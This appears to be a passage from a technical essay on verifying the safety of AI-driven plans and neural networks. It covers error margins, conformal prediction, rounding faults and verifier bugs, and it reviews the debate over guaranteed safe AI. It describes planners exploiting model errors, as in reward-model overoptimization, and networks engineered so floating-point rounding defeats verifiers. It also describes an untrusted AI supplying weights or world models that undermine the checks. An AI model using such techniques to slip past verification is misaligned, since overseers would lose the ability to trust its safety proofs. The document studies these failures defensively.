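The action is safe if the formula and the model are right, the checker has ruled out every violation, and the system carries out the plan it submitted. The checker can't test whether the formula or the model is right, because it receives both as inputs.

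### Error margins for learned models

Suppose a company replaces the formula for stopping distance with a network N fitted to test drives. The obstacle is 2.0 m away, and bound propagation proves that N's output is at most 1.87 m for every input in the plan's box. This proof remains valid even if every test drive was on a dry floor and the real vehicle needs 2.27 m to stop on an oily one.

To reach a conclusion about the real distance, the checker needs a number ε such that the network never underestimates the distance by more than ε anywhere in the box. The real distance is then at most N(x) + ε, so the checker has to prove

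N(x) ≤ 2.0 − ε.

With ε = 0.10 m, the vehicle needs at most 1.97 m and the plan is safe. With ε = 0.15 m, the bound rises to 2.02 m and the check is inconclusive. Model error and loose bounds use up the same 0.13 m of spare distance, so a more accurate network helps as much as a tighter relaxation.

One way to find ε uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a function's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this to the error of a learned model, the difference between the real next state and the predicted one. Suppose the error is at most e at every training point in some region, and every point in the region lies within a distance b of a training point. Moving from the training point to the new one changes the error by at most Lb, so the error anywhere in the region is at most

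ε = Lb + e.

In their one-dimensional example, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186.

Nobody knows L exactly, because it depends on the real dynamics. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by drawing many pairs of points and recording the steepest slope in the error across any pair. They repeat this, fit an extreme-value distribution to the results, and extrapolate to the largest possible slope. They then add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, 97.5% in their tests. Their method needs three such constants, so its safety guarantee holds with a probability of 0.975³, or about 93%. That figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A narrow strip of spilled oil between two sample points could change the braking sharply without affecting the estimate.

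Conformal prediction doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. The company takes 99 test drives that it didn't use for training and sorts them by how much the network underestimated the stopping distance. It then uses the 95th smallest underestimate as ε. If the next drive comes from the same conditions as the 99, its underestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than ε with a probability of at least 95%. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 test drives, and no finite number gives certainty.

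The 95% is an average over drives. If a fleet makes 1,000 drives a day, about 50 of them may exceed the margin, and all 50 could be on wet floors. The Lipschitz bound, if its constant is large enough, holds at every point in the region, as a hard constraint requires. But it can take far more data. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, Knuth and colleagues used nine million training points and another million to estimate the constants.

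Both guarantees can fail when conditions change. Worn brakes alter the real dynamics, so the old Lipschitz estimate no longer applies, and the next drive no longer comes from the same distribution as the 99 test drives. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct conformal prediction by reweighting the test cases. The correction requires knowing how much more or less likely each kind of input has become, and it doesn't cover a change in how the vehicle responds to the same input.

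### Planners that find the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for plans under a learned limit tends to pick the plans that the model gets wrong. Suppose the limit on collision risk is 1%, and the planner considers 100 plans that each have a real risk of 2%. Suppose also that the network's errors in estimating risk are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Each plan then has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit. But there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will appear to meet it, and the planner will then choose a plan with twice the allowed risk.

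James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the best estimate tends to be worse than it looks. Proving bounds on the network's output doesn't help, because the bounds reproduce the network's error. If the planner can submit new plans until one passes, the repeated checks help it find a plan that the network wrongly predicts is safe.

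Selection also undermines the conformal guarantee, because the plan the planner chooses is not a random draw from the test conditions. The company could run its test drives on plans the planner chose. But a new margin changes which plans the planner chooses, so the company would have to test again.

Knuth and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the planner near the training data, where their error bound applies. Their planner also requires that feedback can correct each step's error in the next step, so the errors don't build up. They compared it in simulation with an ordinary planner that ignored the error bound. Both used feedback during execution.

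| System | Guaranteed largest deviation from the plan | Largest observed | Average for the ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 8.7 |
| quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.008 | 10.6 |
| robot arm with seven joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.09 |

In separate tests with obstacles, none of the new planner's 500 quadrotor plans or 20 arm plans led to a collision. The ordinary planner's quadrotor hit an obstacle and its arm hit a table. On the arm, the ordinary planner was nine times as fast, and Knuth and colleagues suspect it exploited unrealistic predictions outside the training data. Their method assumes that the real motion isn't random and that the system has at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out a car with steering and an accelerator.

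The same effect appears with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate them. When they optimised a language model against a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. These scores were goals rather than hard constraints, but a planner can exploit errors in either.

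A checker can enforce a trusted region as another hard constraint by requiring the plan's whole box to lie within a set distance of the training data. This rules out the most extreme mistakes, but the error margin still has to hold for every plan in the region, including the one where the network is most wrong.

### Rounding and the deployed network

Outward rounding keeps bounds valid by rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. Suppose a computer stores three significant digits and adds three copies of 2/3. It stores 2/3 as [0.666, 0.667]. Adding the first two lower ends gives 1.332, which it rounds down to 1.33. Adding the third gives 1.996, which it rounds down to 1.99. The upper ends, rounded up at each step, give 1.34 and then 2.01. The result, [1.99, 2.01], contains the exact sum, 2.

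Outward rounding is slow on some hardware and unavailable in some software. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain that PyTorch, the library behind many verifiers, doesn't let a program control the rounding direction. The verifier PyRAT therefore rounds soundly on a CPU but not on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot tested both versions on nine of the SAT ReLU networks, which encode logical formulas, with a limit of five minutes per network. The CPU version returned an answer for one network. The GPU version returned answers for three, but two of them were false proofs of safety.

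The verifier α,β-CROWN also gave false proofs for two of the nine networks when Tsao and Talbot turned off its initial search for counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, where that search was on, it made no mistakes on these problems. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. That is plausible because a violation in these networks makes certain sums exactly zero and so has no margin. However, the tests don't rule out programming errors. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of processor and gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine networks.

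Outward rounding protects a proof about the network in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds too, and its output may lie outside the proven range. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show this with the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Evaluated from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits, it gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

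Szász and colleagues built such sums into a classifier of handwritten digits, so that the result of the sum determined whether the network answered normally or wrongly. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten verifier configurations, each on a network whose fault appeared in a different precision from the verifier's own, and all ten missed the fault.

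Another version depended on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. Its fault appeared in one of the eight environments tested, and six of the ten configurations missed it. If the operator fixes the precision and the order of every addition, interval propagation in that order is sound for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that, without a fixed order, there are always inputs for which some order of calculation gives bounds that miss a possible result.

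These networks were deliberately built to make proofs fail, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both kinds of network while examining a formally verified program that certifies image classifications. The program calculates a Lipschitz constant from the network's weights, multiplies it by the largest permitted change to the image, and checks that the leading class stays ahead. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

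For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for tiny permitted changes, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none at the sizes people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3. He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to the last hidden layer and subtracting it in the output layer. The addition and subtraction nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic.

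| Altered network | Change to every neuron in the last hidden layer | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| clothing | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| small photos (CIFAR-10) | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an accuracy test would hardly reveal the change.

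Murray's remedy is a second error margin. His program calculates a bound, valid for every permitted input, on how far rounding can move the deployed network's output from its exact value. It then increases the lead required of the top class by that amount. The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and rejects every false certificate he had found. He proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

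A company that trains its own stopping-distance network can probably allow for rounding error by adding a margin of a millimetre. If an untrusted AI system supplies the network, the company needs a proven bound on the rounding error, because the system could have chosen weights that make the error large.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

Researchers have known for years that rounding can cause false proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to efficiently find examples that two verifiers had wrongly declared impossible. Programming errors also cause false proofs, and these errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set of transformer problems. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the organisers later traced the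 result to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides problems with known answers to catch such errors. The team trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at a total of 206 chosen points, while resisting the usual search methods everywhere else. Any tool that declares one of these cases safe must be wrong. The test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

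*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a bug in how a verifier handled "or". Suppose a plan is unsafe if the vehicle can hit a pillar or a wall. The verifier would check each possibility in turn, but its final answer could depend on only the last one. If the vehicle could hit the pillar but not the wall, the verifier could report that no violation existed, even if every bound it calculated was correct.

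In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. One early prototype accounted for 955 of the 1,135 cases. PyRAT was among the five tools with no such cases, but it had given false proofs in Tsao and Talbot's test. A clean competition record is therefore weak evidence of soundness, particularly if a tool finds most violations by trying inputs before it uses its bounds.

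Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems, with a 15-minute limit for each. Most runs ended without an answer, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. Many of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified unsafe programs as safe.

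An independent proof checker can catch a verifier's false proofs, but it cannot detect when the network in the vehicle differs from the one in the proof.

### From written policy to formula

A rule that seems precise in words can be translated into a formula in several ways. "Keep at least 1 m away from people" could mean 1 m from the vehicle's centre or from its edge. If the formula uses the centre and the vehicle extends 0.6 m forward, a plan can pass the check even though the bumper comes within 0.4 m of someone.

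Such choices can matter a great deal. For the 2013 paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from a car journey and the speed limits along the route, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every measurement above the limit. The programmers had to decide how much tolerance to allow and when one offence ended and the next began.

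Language models can produce formal rules quickly, but a rule with correct syntax may have the wrong meaning. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The benchmark covers planning tasks, so the rate for company policies could be quite different. Human review can miss such errors, as it did with some of Soteria's rules.

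A bound-propagation checker can help find such mistakes if two teams translate the same policy separately. The checker looks for an outcome that one formula permits and the other forbids. For the distance rule, it might find a vehicle whose centre is 1.2 m from a person and whose bumper is 0.6 m away. Someone can then decide whether the policy allows that case. If the checker proves that no such outcome exists, the two formulas agree, but both teams may still have misunderstood the policy in the same way.

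### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of checking from vehicles and networks to powerful AI systems. Their framework has three parts: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof. They accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, and that the verifier may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim that proofs are the only path to controllable general AI. They expect AI systems to do the difficult work of finding proofs, which people can check with simple, trusted programs.

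The main objection is that the necessary world models don't exist. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through models, and that most serious AI threats are too complex to model. Predicting what a new molecule does in a human body would require knowledge of biology that nobody has and detailed measurements of that body.

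Supporters of the approach reply that engineers already rely on approximate models for bridges and aircraft, and that a safety model can leave out most details as long as it over-approximates the harmful effects. This works for the warehouse because the company controls the setting. It can limit speeds, keep people out of some aisles and measure the floor. But if an AI system sends messages to thousands of people, a cautious model of their reactions would have to include almost anything they might do. Every reachable set would then contain harmful outcomes, and the checker would return "undecided" for every message. A narrower specification, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company, can be proved, but it covers only one kind of harm.

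Critics also argue that tight bounds require too much computation. Simple intervals become useless in large networks, and tracking every dependence between quantities could take exponential time. Supporters answer that an AI system can write a small program or controller for the task and prove that the program or controller meets the requirements, so nobody has to bound the large network. A system that can't supply this proof isn't allowed to act in a dangerous setting.

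This moves the burden from the checker to the developer. Critics expect a company that applied the rule to every potentially dangerous use to fall far behind its competitors, even after a massive effort to improve verification. The objection is weaker where a regulator imposes the same rule on everyone, or where the task is narrow enough for a small controller. It is strongest for general assistants, which are valuable because they can handle tasks that nobody specified in advance.

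Research since 2024 supports the claim that AI can reduce the work of producing proofs. Murray developed his theory and its Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, while he audited the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. In the 2026 competition, a verifier called Vibecheck came second. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write the code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no recorded errors.

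World models and specifications have progressed less. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop Dalrymple's approach, including tools that help experts write mathematical models of their fields. An AI system can also draft these models, but a proof checker cannot confirm that a draft describes the world correctly, which requires measurements. The system that drafts a model may also be the one whose plans will be checked against it.
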